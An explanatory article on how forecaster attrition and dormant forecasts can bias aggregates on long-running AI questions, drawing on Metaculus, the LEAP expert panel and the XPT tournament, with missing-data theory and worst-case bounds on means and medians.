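# Forecaster attrition on long-running AI questions

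## What it means to stop forecasting on a question that stays open for years

Forecaster attrition is the loss over time of people who once forecast on a question or belonged to a forecasting panel. It matters most for questions that stay open for many years, including several prominent ones about artificial intelligence (AI), such as when a machine will match people across a broad range of tasks or how AI will have affected human society by 2040. Nobody can answer such a question with much authority alone, so organisations gather many answers and combine them into one figure, called the aggregate, which is usually the median. Readers tend to assume that the aggregate reflects what those forecasters currently think.

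Someone who answered a question in 2020 may have lost interest by 2022, even though the question stays open for decades. If many forecasters leave, and they would now answer differently from those who stayed, the aggregate may misrepresent what the original crowd thinks today. Both conditions need evidence, and even establishing who has left is hard, because "inactive" covers several different situations and the organisations that collect forecasts handle them differently.

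### A question that closes in 2199

Metaculus is an online platform where anyone with an account can forecast. One of its longest-running questions, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), opened on 23 August 2020 and closes on 24 December 2199, but Metaculus will resolve it earlier if an AI system meets its criteria before then. Forecasters answer with a probability distribution over dates. In October 2026, the combined distribution had a median of 8 November 2030 and quartiles in March 2028 and October 2036. The median had moved by years in both directions since early 2025.

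The user Anthony (2020) wrote a sister question on Metaculus with a lower bar, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* It opened in January 2020 and closes on the first day of 2200. Anyone who forecast on either question in its first months has had more than six years to reconsider their forecast or forget it.

### Three ways of collecting forecasts

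On an open platform like Metaculus, users can enter a forecast on any day while a question is open, revise it as often as they like, and stop at any time. According to Metaculus' *FAQ*, the site's Community Prediction is the median of each user's most recent forecast, with newer forecasts given more weight.

A fixed tournament adds a start, an end and usually prize money. Metaculus divides a tournament's prize pool when the tournament finishes, and a forecaster's share grows with both the number of forecasts and their accuracy. A tournament can end long before its questions close. *What will world real GDP growth per capita be in the following years?* (RyanBeck, 2022) is a group of questions about economics, not AI, asked for a tournament with a $20,000 prize pool. The tournament closes in May 2027, but the group stays open until January 2123, which leaves more than 95 years of forecasting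 with no prize from that tournament.

The organisers of a forecasting panel recruit a list of members, often for pay, and send them a questionnaire at intervals. Each round is called a wave. The main example for AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. The panel also includes members of the public and superforecasters, who were selected for high accuracy in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote explanations that averaged 92 words. For most questions, the institute reports the median of the answers it received in that wave.

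LEAP also differs from Metaculus in how long each question stays open. Most waves bring new questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes Wave 4 as covering AI research, company valuations and data centre construction. The institute did not return to a Wave 1 question, on AI's impact on society by 2040, until Wave 8, according to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). A panel can therefore lose members month after month while most of its questions have no attrition, because the organisers asked them only once.

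### What "inactive" can mean

A Metaculus user or LEAP panelist who entered no forecast on a particular AI question this year may never have answered it. If so, their absence is a question of who takes part at all, which is a separate problem from attrition.

A forecaster who stops answering may have missed one wave because of a deadline or a holiday and be about to answer the next, or may have left for good. An observer can only presume that a departure is permanent, because people do come back. Johnson, Luciani and colleagues (2026) note that participants in the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters, which covers inflation and other economic variables, skip rounds and reappear after long gaps.

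A formal withdrawal is much clearer, because the person tells the platform to take down their forecast or the organisers to take their name off the list. Other people leave an old forecast unchanged because they still agree with it.

Dormant forecasts cause most of the difficulty. These are forecasts that remain on record although the forecaster has stopped revising or confirming them on the site. Suppose that Ruth and Omar both gave 2045 as their median date for general AI in March 2021, and that neither has entered anything since. Ruth rereads the question every March, considers the year's developments and decides that 2045 still looks right. Omar has forgotten that the site exists. Their records are identical and both forecasts are dormant, but Ruth still follows the question. If asked tomorrow, she would say 2045, while Omar's answer is unknown.

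Ruth's and Omar's records are identical, so no statistical method can use them to tell the two apart. Discarding old forecasts removes Ruth's current judgement along with Omar's stale one, while keeping them counts Omar as still participating. Page-visit logs would help somewhat, since Ruth opens the page once a year, but a visit is weak evidence that a forecaster still agrees with an earlier forecast.

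Metaculus has tried to get the missing information from forecasters with a button, announced in *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions*, that re-enters a person's existing forecast with today's date. If Ruth presses it each March, her record will differ from Omar's. But she had little reason to press it. According to the announcement, reaffirming would not affect users' own scores and was worth doing for the sake of the aggregate. Pressing the button is good evidence that a forecaster still holds the opinion, but failing to press it is hardly evidence of anything, because Omar wouldn't press it and Ruth might not bother to.

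### What happens to a silent forecaster

The same silence has different consequences on a platform and in a panel.

| Situation | Open platform | Panel wave |
|---|---|---|
| Never answered the question | No forecast in the aggregate | No answer in the aggregate |
| Missed one round | Old forecast stays in | Absent from that wave only |
| Left for good | Old forecast stays in until it expires | Absent from every later wave |
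| Formally withdrew | Forecast drops out from that moment | Absent from every later wave |
| Still agrees, does nothing | Old forecast stays in until it expires | Absent, although the opinion is current |

Metaculus illustrates withdrawal with a five-day question and three hypothetical forecasters. Alex enters 80% on the first day and leaves it there. Bailey enters 60% on the first day and withdraws after the third. Cedar enters 20% on the second day and leaves it there. In this example the aggregate behaves as a plain median. It starts at 70%, falls to 60% when Cedar arrives, and falls to 50% on the fourth day, when only 80% and 20% remain, although nobody has changed their mind. If Bailey had stopped logging in without withdrawing, the median would have stayed at 60%, so the aggregate depends on whether a forecaster who loses interest formally withdraws.

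Alex does nothing after the first day but has the best score of the three when the question resolves Yes, because Metaculus scores a forecast for as long as it stands. Inactivity can be the right strategy, which is another reason not to assume that an inactive forecaster has quit.

If a forecaster leaves without withdrawing a forecast, Metaculus by default withdraws it once 10% of the question's lifetime has passed without an update or reaffirmation. It emails a reminder first. The forecaster can reaffirm later but earns no score for the gap. This changes Ruth's incentives, at least on short questions. On a question that runs for a year, her forecast would lapse after about five weeks, and she would lose points by ignoring the email.

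The result is very different for the general AI question. It runs from August 2020 to December 2199, a little over 179 years, and a tenth of that is nearly 18 years. A forecast made on the opening day would lapse in the summer of 2038, more than seven years after the crowd's current median date for general AI. The period depends entirely on the closing date, which has little to do with when anyone expects general AI. If the question closed at the start of 2060, forecasts would lapse after about four years. The FAQ mentions no upper limit in years, though Metaculus may apply one, and it does not explain how the rule treats forecasts older than the feature itself. If the rule works as written, the default has not yet removed any forecasts from this question, and Omar's forecast of 2045 will stand until 2039.

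Users can change the percentage in their account settings, but this is a clumsy remedy. A setting of roughly 0.6% would make a forecast on the general AI question lapse after one year, but it would also make a forecast on a one-year question lapse after about two days. Metaculus's developer documentation describes an optional end time for individual forecasts, which is more precise. Ruth could use that to remind herself, but Omar won't because he has forgotten the site.

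A panel has no standing forecasts, so an expert's old opinion does not carry over into a new wave, but their current opinion counts only if they answer again. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) summarises answers that 277 experts gave between 18 August and 15 September 2025. The panel has 339 members, which leaves 62 without an answer. Not all 62 should be counted as leavers, because the total does not distinguish the few who may have quit from those who may have skipped a month or joined the panel after Wave 2.

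Leaving out absent forecasters can distort comparisons between waves. Johnson and colleagues observe that the set of predictions submitted to the European survey changes from quarter to quarter, and that standard ways of combining them can produce jumps that reflect the make-up of the panel rather than economic news. These methods are equal weighting, dropping the missing forecasters and rescaling the rest, and improvised ways of filling in the gaps. The evidence is about economists forecasting inflation, but the mechanism is the same as in Metaculus' example of Alex, Bailey and Cedar, and it requires only a changing list of respondents.

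### What the number of forecasters counts

In October 2026, Metaculus showed 1.8k forecasters for its question on weakly general AI and 1.9k for the one on general AI. These counts don't necessarily mean that nearly two thousand people are following the questions.

Metaculus's developer documentation defines the forecaster count as the number of unique forecasters and lists the total number of forecasts separately. Its notice to developers makes the same distinction. The documentation's sample record, a 2020 question about deaths from COVID-19, has 546 forecasters and 2,760 forecasts, or about five each on average. That average could come from a few people who revised weekly and hundreds who forecast once.

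The evidence suggests that Metaculus's forecaster counts are cumulative, though none of these documents specifies whether they still include people who withdraw. The totals have risen at every reading. Metaculus listed 1,499 forecasters on the general AI question in February 2025, 1.8k in October 2025 and 1.9k in October 2026. On the weakly general AI question, it listed 1,554 in December 2024, 1.7k in October 2025 and 1.8k in October 2026.

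These readings allow a rough bound on recent activity. The total for the general AI question rose by about 400 between February 2025 and October 2026, so about 400 people must have entered their first forecast in those twenty months. The totals don't show when the other 1,500 or so were last active. Any of them may have revised a forecast last week or not looked at the question since 2020. The number who forecast at all in that period is therefore between about 400 and about 1,900, and someone who first forecast in March 2025 may have stopped following the question by October 2026.

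New forecasters can also arrive in large groups. In early 2025, Metaculus reported over 3,000 forecasters in one annual contest and more than 17,000 registrations for another, with record numbers of newcomers to the site. The displayed totals don't show whether any of them went on to the AI questions or came back after the contests ended.

Metaculus does have a more useful number. Its data output for the question group on GDP growth gives an overall total of 66 forecasters, and also the number of forecasters included in an aggregate at each point in its history. Since withdrawn forecasts leave the aggregate, this second number should fall when people withdraw or their forecasts expire. But on a question where forecasts take 18 years to expire, it would fall very little, and it would still include both Ruth and Omar. An analyst would need the date of each person's latest forecast to learn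 how many people have forecast on the general AI question in the past year, and would have to ask the rest whether they still agree with their forecasts.

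## When attrition biases an aggregate, and against what standard

Even a complete list of the people who have left a question would not show whether its aggregate is misleading. That also depends on what the leavers would say today, what the aggregate does with their old answers, and whose opinion a reader takes the aggregate to express. The argument that attrition makes these aggregates misleading has five steps:

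1. Many of the people who forecast on a long-running question stop.
2. Whether they stop is related to what they would now forecast.
3. The aggregate gives them less say than it should, or it counts an opinion they no longer hold.
4. So the aggregate differs from the present view of the target crowd, which is the group whose opinion it should express.
5. That difference makes the aggregate less accurate.

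The first three steps are claims that evidence could support or undermine. Step 4 does not quite follow from them. Suppose that people who expect general AI within five years and people who expect it after 2100 get bored and leave in equal numbers. Leaving is then strongly related to opinion, but the median stays where it was. The aggregate shifts only if the leavers lean far enough in one direction to move it. Household surveys have also had attrition that was related to what they measured but caused little bias. *Attrition and Non-Response in Panel Data* (2007), which is about a Canadian labour survey, cites earlier work by Van den Berg and Lindeboom, who found that attrition was significantly related to the length of people's spells in the labour market, but that ignoring the relationship caused little bias.

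Step 5 does not follow from step 4, because an aggregate can misrepresent a crowd and be closer to the truth as a result, for instance if the worse forecasters left.

### Three standards for the same aggregate

Suppose 100 people joined a panel and forecast when general AI would arrive. Sixty of them, the stayers, forecast both then and now, and their current dates average 2035. The other 40, the leavers, forecast only at the start. If someone asked the leavers today, their dates would average 2050. The panel publishes the stayers' average of 2035, although the average for all 100 would be 2041.

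The published figure is six years too early when measured against the original participants' present view. This is the right standard for a reader who wants to know how the same group's opinion has changed since the question opened.

Many readers care more about a wider population, such as all AI researchers, which the original 100 may never have represented. If AI researchers as a whole would average 2036, losing the 40 leavers narrowed the gap between the panel's figure and theirs from five years to one. A panel that replaces its leavers well, with joiners who forecast only at the later date, could track the wider population even if every original member left.

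*Assessing the Temporal Variation of Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Engelberg, Manski and Williams, 2009) sets out what this second standard requires. It studies the American Survey of Professional Forecasters, which covers inflation and other economic variables but not AI. An analyst who treats each quarter's answers as a random sample of potential forecasters must assume that the organisers recruit at random from a stable population and that members miss surveys or leave for reasons unrelated to their expectations. The researchers found no basis for either assumption. They had the impression that recruitment depended on whom the staff considered suitable and who was willing to serve. The first assumption is even harder to justify for an open platform, where forecasters recruit themselves.

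The third standard is the actual outcome. If general AI arrives in 2033, the stayers' average of 2035 is off by two years and the full group's average of 2041 by eight. If it arrives in 2045, the stayers' average is off by ten years and the full group's by four. The stayers' average is more accurate if general AI arrives before 2038 and less accurate if it arrives after, although the gap between the two averages is the same in every case.

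Attrition would consistently improve accuracy only if more skilled forecasters were more likely to stay. Forecasters do differ in skill, at least in economics. Rich and Tracy (2021), in *All Forecasters Are Not the Same*, found systematic differences in predictive performance among members of the European Central Bank's panel, but that finding doesn't show whether the better forecasters stay.

The standards also differ in what they require. Anyone with the leavers' email addresses can ask for their current views, and a survey can estimate what AI researchers think, but nobody can check forecasts on the general AI question against the truth until it resolves. Engelberg and colleagues draw a similar distinction when discussing work by Capistrán and Timmermann, who also dealt with forecasters coming and going but looked for the combination of forecasts that best predicts the outcome. A method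 can do that well and still describe the panel's beliefs poorly.

### Three kinds of missing forecast

Statisticians would treat the leavers' present forecasts as missing data. The usual classification, which goes back to a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin, is based on whether the chance that an answer is missing depends on the answer itself. *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) gives precise definitions. Let Y be everyone's answers, including unrecorded ones, and M the pattern of which answers are missing.

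Data are missing completely at random if the probability of M does not depend on Y at all. Suppose a fault in the panel's mailing software deletes 40 of 100 forecasters' addresses at random, and those 40 people never receive another invitation. Their views on AI had no effect on whose addresses were deleted, so the stayers' average is unbiased, but it is less precise. The standard error of the mean rises by about 29%. *Handling Attrition in Longitudinal Studies* (2013) describes a smaller effective sample as the best case for attrition.

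Data are missing at random if, given the recorded answers, the probability of M does not depend on the missing ones. In a panel, under this condition, whether a person leaves may depend on what they said in earlier waves but not on the unseen answer in the wave they missed, according to *Raking for estimation and inference in panel models with nonignorable attrition* (2025).

The term "missing at random" misleads people, because the raw average can still be wrong. Suppose that in 2021 fifty people forecast that AI would arrive in 2035 and fifty forecast 2065, and that nobody has changed their mind since. The people who expect AI late find the question dull, so only 20 of them remain, compared with 40 of the others. The remaining forecasters average 2045, while the full group would average 2050. Because leavers and stayers agree within each half, an analyst can correct the bias by weighting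 each remaining 2065 forecast by 2.5 and each remaining 2035 forecast by 1.25, which restores the average to 2050. Raking and propensity weights are more elaborate versions of the same correction.

Data are missing not at random if a forecaster's chance of leaving depends on the unseen answer even after the analyst accounts for everything on record. For example, two researchers of the same age at the same university both forecast in 2021 that general AI would arrive in 2045. In 2025, one of them spends a month working with AI coding agents, changes her forecast to 2029, and stops answering surveys because she thinks the remaining time is better spent on other things. The other still believes 2045 and keeps answering. Nothing recorded before the first researcher left distinguishes the two, so counting the second one twice to make up for her absence would replace a forecast of 2029 with one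 of 2045.

The first two kinds of attrition are ignorable, meaning that leaving is unrelated to what people would now forecast once the analyst accounts for their recorded characteristics. The third kind is non-ignorable. The labels for these kinds have changed over time. Seaman and colleagues point out that Rubin's 1976 paper did not mention "missing completely at random", and that his definition of "missing at random" covers only the pattern of gaps that actually occurred, whereas most later authors require the condition to hold for every pattern that could have occurred. If a wave happened to lose nobody, it would satisfy Rubin's definition even if members' opinions had strongly affected their risk of leaving. The later definition is the relevant one for judging whether a panel will stay representative.

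An analyst cannot tell which kind applies from the answers that came in, because the difference lies in the missing ones. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) describes Rubin's missing-at-random condition as untestable, but also as the weakest simple condition under which an analyst can safely ignore how the gaps arose, which helps explain why people rely on it so heavily. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, considers the condition rarely credible for data collected by passive observation. *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* (2024) calls the stronger condition, missing completely at random, implausible for voluntary surveys.

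Forecasters' reasons for leaving can make one kind of attrition more likely than another. The administrators of the American survey told Engelberg and colleagues that they didn't know why some members fail to respond, but guessed at workload and holidays. Those reasons seem fairly harmless for inflation forecasts. Workload is more of a concern on an AI question, because rapid improvement in the models might both keep an engineer at an AI company too busy to forecast and lead that engineer to favor an early date.

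### How large the bias is

For a mean, the bias has an exact formula. Let m be the share of the original participants who have left, S the mean of the stayers' forecasts, and L the mean of what the leavers would forecast now. The mean of the full group is

(1 − m) × S + m × L

and the bias of the stayers' mean is the difference between S and that figure:

S − [(1 − m) × S + m × L] = m × (S − L)

In the panel of 100, m is 0.4, S is 2035 and L is 2050, so the bias is 0.4 × (2035 − 2050) = −6 years.

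In an example from Engelberg and colleagues, two of four economists expect inflation of 4% and two expect 2%, so their mean is 3%. If one of those who expect 2% skips the next survey and nobody changes their mind, the mean rises to 3.33%. The formula gives the same shift of 0.33 percentage points, a quarter of the gap between 3.33% and 2%.

Because the two factors multiply, a high attrition rate alone doesn't show that an aggregate is badly biased. Losing 80% of a panel causes no bias if the leavers would now give the same average as the stayers. Even if the two groups' averages are 15 years apart, the bias is only nine months when 5% of the panel has left. The gap also varies by question. Leavers and stayers might disagree by decades about general AI and hardly at all about next year's chip prices, so the same panel could produce a biased aggregate for the first question and a sound one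 for the second. *Nonresponse Bias Analysis in Longitudinal Studies* (2022) makes the same point about panel surveys in general, where the bias depends on the particular analysis as well as on how respondents and nonrespondents differ.

The formula assumes that leavers drop out of the aggregate, as they do in a panel. On a platform that keeps dormant forecasts, the aggregate includes the leavers' old answers. If those old answers average D, and every forecast counts equally, the bias becomes

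[(1 − m) × S + m × D] − [(1 − m) × S + m × L] = m × (D − L)

If a platform keeps leavers' last forecasts in the aggregate, the bias depends on how far the leavers' views have moved since, and not on the stayers' mean. Suppose 60 stayers average 2035, and 40 leavers last averaged 2045 but would now average 2050. Keeping the old forecasts makes the aggregate 2 years too early, while deleting them makes it 6 years too early. If the leavers had instead last averaged 2060, and several years of AI news had since brought them to 2035, keeping their forecasts would make the aggregate 10 years too late and deleting them would leave no bias. Whether a platform should keep dormant forecasts therefore depends on whether leavers' current views are closer to their old forecasts or to the stayers' views. Metaculus gives newer forecasts more weight, which is a compromise between keeping old forecasts and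 deleting them.

Most AI aggregates are medians, which have no equally simple formula. A median depends on how many leavers would fall on each side of it, not on how far away they are. If one of the 100 participants would now say 2090 instead of 2050, the mean rises by almost five months, while a median of 2040 does not move. This protects the aggregate from a few leavers with extreme views, but not from a group of leavers who mostly fall on one side.

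### What the data allow without any assumptions

Nobody has L, but it is possible to work out every value it could take. The economist Charles Manski began developing this approach in 1989, and *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari 2020) introduces it with his original example, which is a case of attrition. A researcher interviews a sample of homeless people and wants to know how many have a home six months later, but can find only some of them again. The researcher learns which of those people have homes, but anywhere from none to all of the rest could have one.

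The same reasoning works for any forecast on a limited scale. Suppose a question asks for the probability that general AI arrives by 2040, and the 60% of original participants who remain give an average answer of 30%. They contribute 0.6 × 30, or 18 percentage points, to the full group's mean. That mean would be 18% if everyone who left would now answer 0%, and 18 + 40, or 58%, if they would all answer 100%. The original group's current mean therefore lies between 18% and 58%, and the recorded forecasts do not narrow that range. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) shows that such bounds are the best available without additional information or assumptions.

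On a scale from 0 to 100%, the width of the range equals the missing share, here 40 percentage points. A bigger panel with the same attrition rate would have a range of the same width, because it would have more leavers as well as stayers.

This method fails for the mean of forecast dates. A forecaster who left could have answered 2500, or never, and Molinari notes that the bounds on a mean are informative only if the scale has limits. Even if a question accepted only dates between 2026 and 2199, and the 60 stayers averaged 2035, the mean for the full group could be anywhere between 2031 and 2101.

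Medians do much better. Suppose first that all the leavers would give earlier dates than any stayer. They make up a share m of the full group, so to reach the halfway point an analyst has to count off a further 0.5 − m of the group from among the stayers, starting with the earliest dates. Stayers are only 1 − m of the group, so this point is the stayers' quantile at

(0.5 − m) / (1 − m)

Now suppose that all the leavers would give later dates than any stayer. The whole of the first half must then come from the stayers, and the median is their quantile at

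0.5 / (1 − m)

If 30% of the forecasters have left, the true median of the full group lies between the 29th and 71st percentiles of the dates given by those who stayed.

| Share who have left | Earliest possible median | Latest possible median |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44th percentile of stayers | 56th percentile of stayers |
| 25% | 33rd | 67th |
| 30% | 29th | 71st |
| 40% | 17th | 83rd |
| 45% | 9th | 91st |
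| More than 50% | No bound | No bound |

Once more than half have left, the leavers are a majority and could put the median anywhere.

When exactly a third of the forecasters have left, the bounds are the quartiles of the stayers' individual answers. The quartiles that Metaculus shows for general AI are unsuitable because they describe a combined probability distribution, which also reflects how unsure each person is.

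In Wave 2 of LEAP, 62 of the 339 experts had no answer. Even if all 62 count as leavers, the bounds imply that the median of the whole panel must lie between the 39th and 61st percentiles of the answers received. That range is narrow on a question where the experts broadly agree.

The public totals for Metaculus's general AI question confirm recent activity for only about 400 of its 1,900 forecasters. If the target crowd is everyone who has ever forecast on the question, the share whose present view is unknown could be anywhere from near zero to nearly 80%. The public figures therefore don't establish that there is any bound on the bias.

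### Whether worst cases are too pessimistic

The standard complaint about these bounds is that they are too wide to be useful. Manski traces it to the statistician William Cochran. In 1954 Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey suggested allowing for the largest error that missing answers could cause in a survey. By 1977 Cochran had played the idea down because it produced errors too large to be useful. Alrababah, Casalis and colleagues (2025) raise the same problem in *Reducing attrition in phone-based panel surveys*, after several years of re-interviewing Syrian refugees in Lebanon.

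The complaint is partly right. Nobody believes that all 40 leavers would say 0%, or that all 40 would say 100%, so the ends of the range are poor guesses at the actual bias. A wide range is not evidence that attrition has distorted the aggregate.

The stayers' 30% can stand for the whole group only if the leavers average exactly 30% too, which is a much more specific assumption than any the bounds rely on. Stronger assumptions allow a more precise conclusion but make it less credible, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. The width of the bounds measures how much of the precision in a single published figure comes from assumptions about people who gave no answer.

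Wide bounds can also settle some questions. *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* makes this point about comparisons between populations. If 70 of 100 participants remain and 63 of them expect general AI before 2060, then a majority of the original 100 expect the same, whatever the other 30 think.

An analyst who wants a narrower range can add assumptions one at a time and see how much each one narrows it. Some people leave for reasons that clearly have nothing to do with their forecasts. In a study of HIV in Malawi, *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) separates results missing through careless data collection from those missing for reasons that might be linked to HIV status. An analyst could make the same distinction in an AI panel. If a mailing fault accounts for 20 of the 40 leavers, those 20 should resemble the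 other 80 participants, and the analyst can set them aside. Sixty of the remaining 80 have answered, with an average forecast of 30%, so the range shrinks from 18–58% to 22.5–47.5%.

Engelberg and colleagues propose a different restriction, which uses the leavers' old forecasts. They assume that an absent forecaster has revised their view by no more than the largest revisions among people who answered both times. If the 40 leavers' last recorded dates averaged 2045, and the stayers' largest revisions since then were 8 years earlier and 6 years later, the leavers' present average should lie between 2037 and 2051. That puts the full group's mean between about 2036 and 2041, a range of less than 6 years, compared with almost 70 under the limited date scale. Under this assumption, the stayers' average of 2035 is at least slightly too early.

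How far to trust the restriction depends on how stable people's opinions are. Engelberg and colleagues justify it on the grounds that differences between forecasters persist, but this persistence seems to fade in their own data. The correlation between the same economists' central inflation forecasts was 0.48 for surveys one year apart and 0.11 for surveys four years apart. Those economists were predicting a different year's inflation each time, so opinions about a single event such as general AI may well last longer. But many of the gaps on AI questions are longer than four years. The restriction also fails for anyone who left because their opinion had changed unusually fast. The researcher who moved from 2045 to 2029 and then quit had revised their forecast by 16 years, twice the largest move towards an earlier date among the people who stayed.

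## Who stops taking part, and whether their views differ

Attrition is easiest to measure in a panel, because the organisers count the responses in every wave. Murphy and colleagues report that the number of experts completing the LEAP survey fell by 23% from Wave 1 to Wave 2 and by 4% from Wave 2 to Wave 3. These figures suggest that a sizeable group of experts stopped after one wave and nearly everyone else continued.

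The 23% seems inconsistent with the panel's other numbers. Wave 2 had 277 experts, so a fall of 23% would mean that about 360 completed Wave 1, but only 339 completed any of the first three waves. The fall among experts was therefore 18% at most. The 4% doesn't quite fit either. Murphy and colleagues also give each group's fall from Wave 2 to Wave 3, and the Forecasting Research Institute gives each group's size in Wave 2, so readers can work out roughly how many people each percentage represents.

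| Group | Respondents in Wave 2 | Fall by Wave 3 | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 60 | 1.7% | 1 |
| Computer scientists | 63 | 4.7% | 3 |
| Industry professionals | 57 | 5.3% | 3 |
| Policy researchers | 97 | 7.2% | 7 |
| Superforecasters | 58 | 3.5% | 2 |
| Members of the public | 1,022 | 3.8% | 39 |

The four expert groups lost about 14 of 277 people (5%), and all six groups together lost about 55 of 1,357 (4%). Both published figures most likely describe the whole panel, three-quarters of which is members of the public.

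The table also shows that the differences between expert groups mean little. Policy researchers appear to have left at four times the rate of economists, but only seven policy researchers and one economist left. At the experts' overall rate of 5%, the policy group would have lost about five people.

### Why completions understate turnover

Even when completions are counted accurately, the drop between waves can understate how many people left, because others may have joined or returned. If 14 fewer experts answered Wave 3 than Wave 2, perhaps 14 left and nobody joined, or perhaps 50 left and 36 joined or returned.

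The published totals limit how many Wave 2 experts could have missed Wave 3. About 277 experts completed Wave 2 and about 263 completed Wave 3, all of them among the 339 who completed at least one of the first three waves. At least 277 + 263 − 339 = 201 people must therefore have completed both. That means between 14 and 76 of the Wave 2 experts, or 5% to 27%, missed Wave 3. The net fall of 5% is the low end of that range.

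Fewer respondent counts are available for later waves. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of Wave 4 and its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which covers Wave 9, both give the survey dates but not the number of respondents. Wave 4 was open for 30 days, but Waves 8 and 9 were open for only about three weeks each, so a forecaster could miss either one by taking a long holiday.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 264 experts and superforecasters completed both Wave 1 and Wave 8 of LEAP. At most 399 completed Wave 1, so at least 66% of them were still answering, or had returned, nine months later. The public totals for Metaculus's general AI question can't establish retention nearly that high. Still, up to about a third of LEAP's original experts and superforecasters may have left within a year, and the questions they answered run to 2040 and beyond.

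### What LEAP asks of its members

LEAP takes a lot of time. On each of the first three surveys, the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes, the median expert 44, and the median member of the public 29. Murphy and colleagues think these times are probably underestimates, because the timer stops when someone leaves the page, even to look up something relevant. The institute tells members to expect 30 to 40 minutes. For comparison, the Pew Research Center aims for 10 to 15 minutes in its American Trends Panel, which surveys the public on a range of subjects.

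Experts earn $166.67 for each survey they complete, or $2,000 for a full year of 12. Superforecasters earn half as much, and members of the public earn $8 a survey. Accurate forecasts and the best written explanations can also win prizes. Based on each group's median completion time, the basic payments are about $227 an hour for experts, $56 for superforecasters and $17 for the public.

In Wave 2, 58 of the panel's 60 superforecasters (97%) took part, compared with 82% of the experts and about 73% of the public. Pay doesn't explain the difference, since superforecasters spent twice as long on each survey as experts, for half the money. They had already stayed with earlier tournaments long enough to build a record of accuracy, so the institute had in effect recruited people who don't give up on forecasting easily. The institute chose experts for their work on AI or economics, and many may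 never have made a numerical forecast before.

### Leaving a tournament and skipping a question

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the same institute ran in 2022, required more of its participants. According to Hadshar, who wrote up its AI results with the institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts about threats to humanity over four months. They worked through four stages, individually and in groups, and the incentives rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

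Far fewer than 169 people forecast on AI timelines. One question asked for the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm, by a given year, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Depending on the year, 27 to 32 superforecasters and 12 to 15 experts answered it. Another asked when an AI system would pass a set of four tests, including a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell the machine from a person. Between 32 and 34 superforecasters and 23 or 24 experts answered that question.

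Many of the forecasters missing from those numbers had skipped the Bostrom question but stayed in the project. When the institute sent participants a closing survey between November 2022 and February 2023, 78 superforecasters and 59 experts answered a question about AGI. Roughly 47 of those superforecasters and 45 of those experts had given no forecast on the Bostrom question during the tournament. Counting them as dropouts would make attrition look several times worse than it was.

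The closing survey does suggest some real attrition, mostly among experts. Only two superforecasters failed to respond, compared with 30 experts, or about a third of the experts. That figure may overstate how many experts gave up, because the survey carried no incentives. Some of the 30 may have worked on the tournament until its last day and then skipped the survey.

Skipping a question can distort an aggregate just as leaving can, if the people who choose to answer have unusual views. The XPT allows a rare check on this because one question appeared with the same wording in both the tournament and the closing survey. The question was whether world economic output would grow by more than 15% in any single year by 2100. The institute treated such growth as a sign of transformative AI.

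| Group | Median in the tournament, among people who also answered the closing survey | Median in the closing survey |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.75% (34 people) | 3% (78 people) |
| All experts | 16.9% (10 people) | 10% (58 people) |
| Experts in the relevant field | 25% (5 people) | 5% (23 people) |

Superforecasters who chose to answer during the tournament resembled the other superforecasters, but experts who volunteered thought explosive growth more likely than the wider group of experts did. ChatGPT's release while the closing survey was open seems more likely to have raised the later answers than lowered them. However, the 25% is the median of only five people, which is one person's forecast, so a single different volunteer could have changed it a lot. Some experts may also have answered less carefully when there was no reward for accuracy.

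### What participants remember about losing interest

A few XPT participants described their experience in an online discussion of the results. One said they had engaged less than they wanted because of the effort involved and their falling motivation. They had found a note saying that one initial forecast, on a pandemic question, took about 90 minutes. As they remembered it, feedback from teammates often took more than a week to arrive, and by then they had forgotten most of their own reasoning. Their team had about a dozen members, most of them anonymous, and they thought teams of three to five would have held their interest better.

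Another participant remembered effort and incentives fading over the months. By the time superforecasters and experts began exchanging arguments with each other, people had been working for a long time and did not have to post on the forum. This participant thought fatigue partly explained why the two groups failed to agree, but that other reasons mattered more.

These recollections come from a few people who cared enough to join the discussion afterwards, so they can't show how common the experience was. They also describe people doing less rather than leaving. Still, none of the complaints is about the forecasts themselves. Slow feedback and a 90-minute pandemic question would tire someone who expects AGI in 2035 about as much as someone who expects it in 2090. If most forecasters leave for reasons like these, a panel can lose many members and keep much the same average forecast.

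### Comparing the views of leavers and stayers

A direct test of the second premise would compare what leavers and stayers now think. The XPT evidence falls well short of that, but Hadshar reports something related. To compare the closing survey with the tournament, the institute recalculated the tournament medians using only the people who had answered both. Comparing those medians with the medians for all participants shows how much difference those who didn't answer the closing survey made.

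Excluding forecasters who didn't answer the closing survey changed the medians very little. The superforecasters' median probability that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050 was 20.5% among all who answered and 21% among those who also answered the closing survey. The experts' median was 45.5% in both groups. On explosive growth, the experts' median was 19% among all who answered and 16.9% among those who stayed for the closing survey.

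The two sets of forecasters on the AGI question were almost the same people. Between 12 and 15 experts had answered it in the tournament, and between 12 and 14 of them answered the closing survey. Although 30 experts missed the closing survey, only about one had ever given a forecast on AGI. The views of the other 29 or so did not affect either median, so comparing the medians cannot show whether those experts held different views on AGI.

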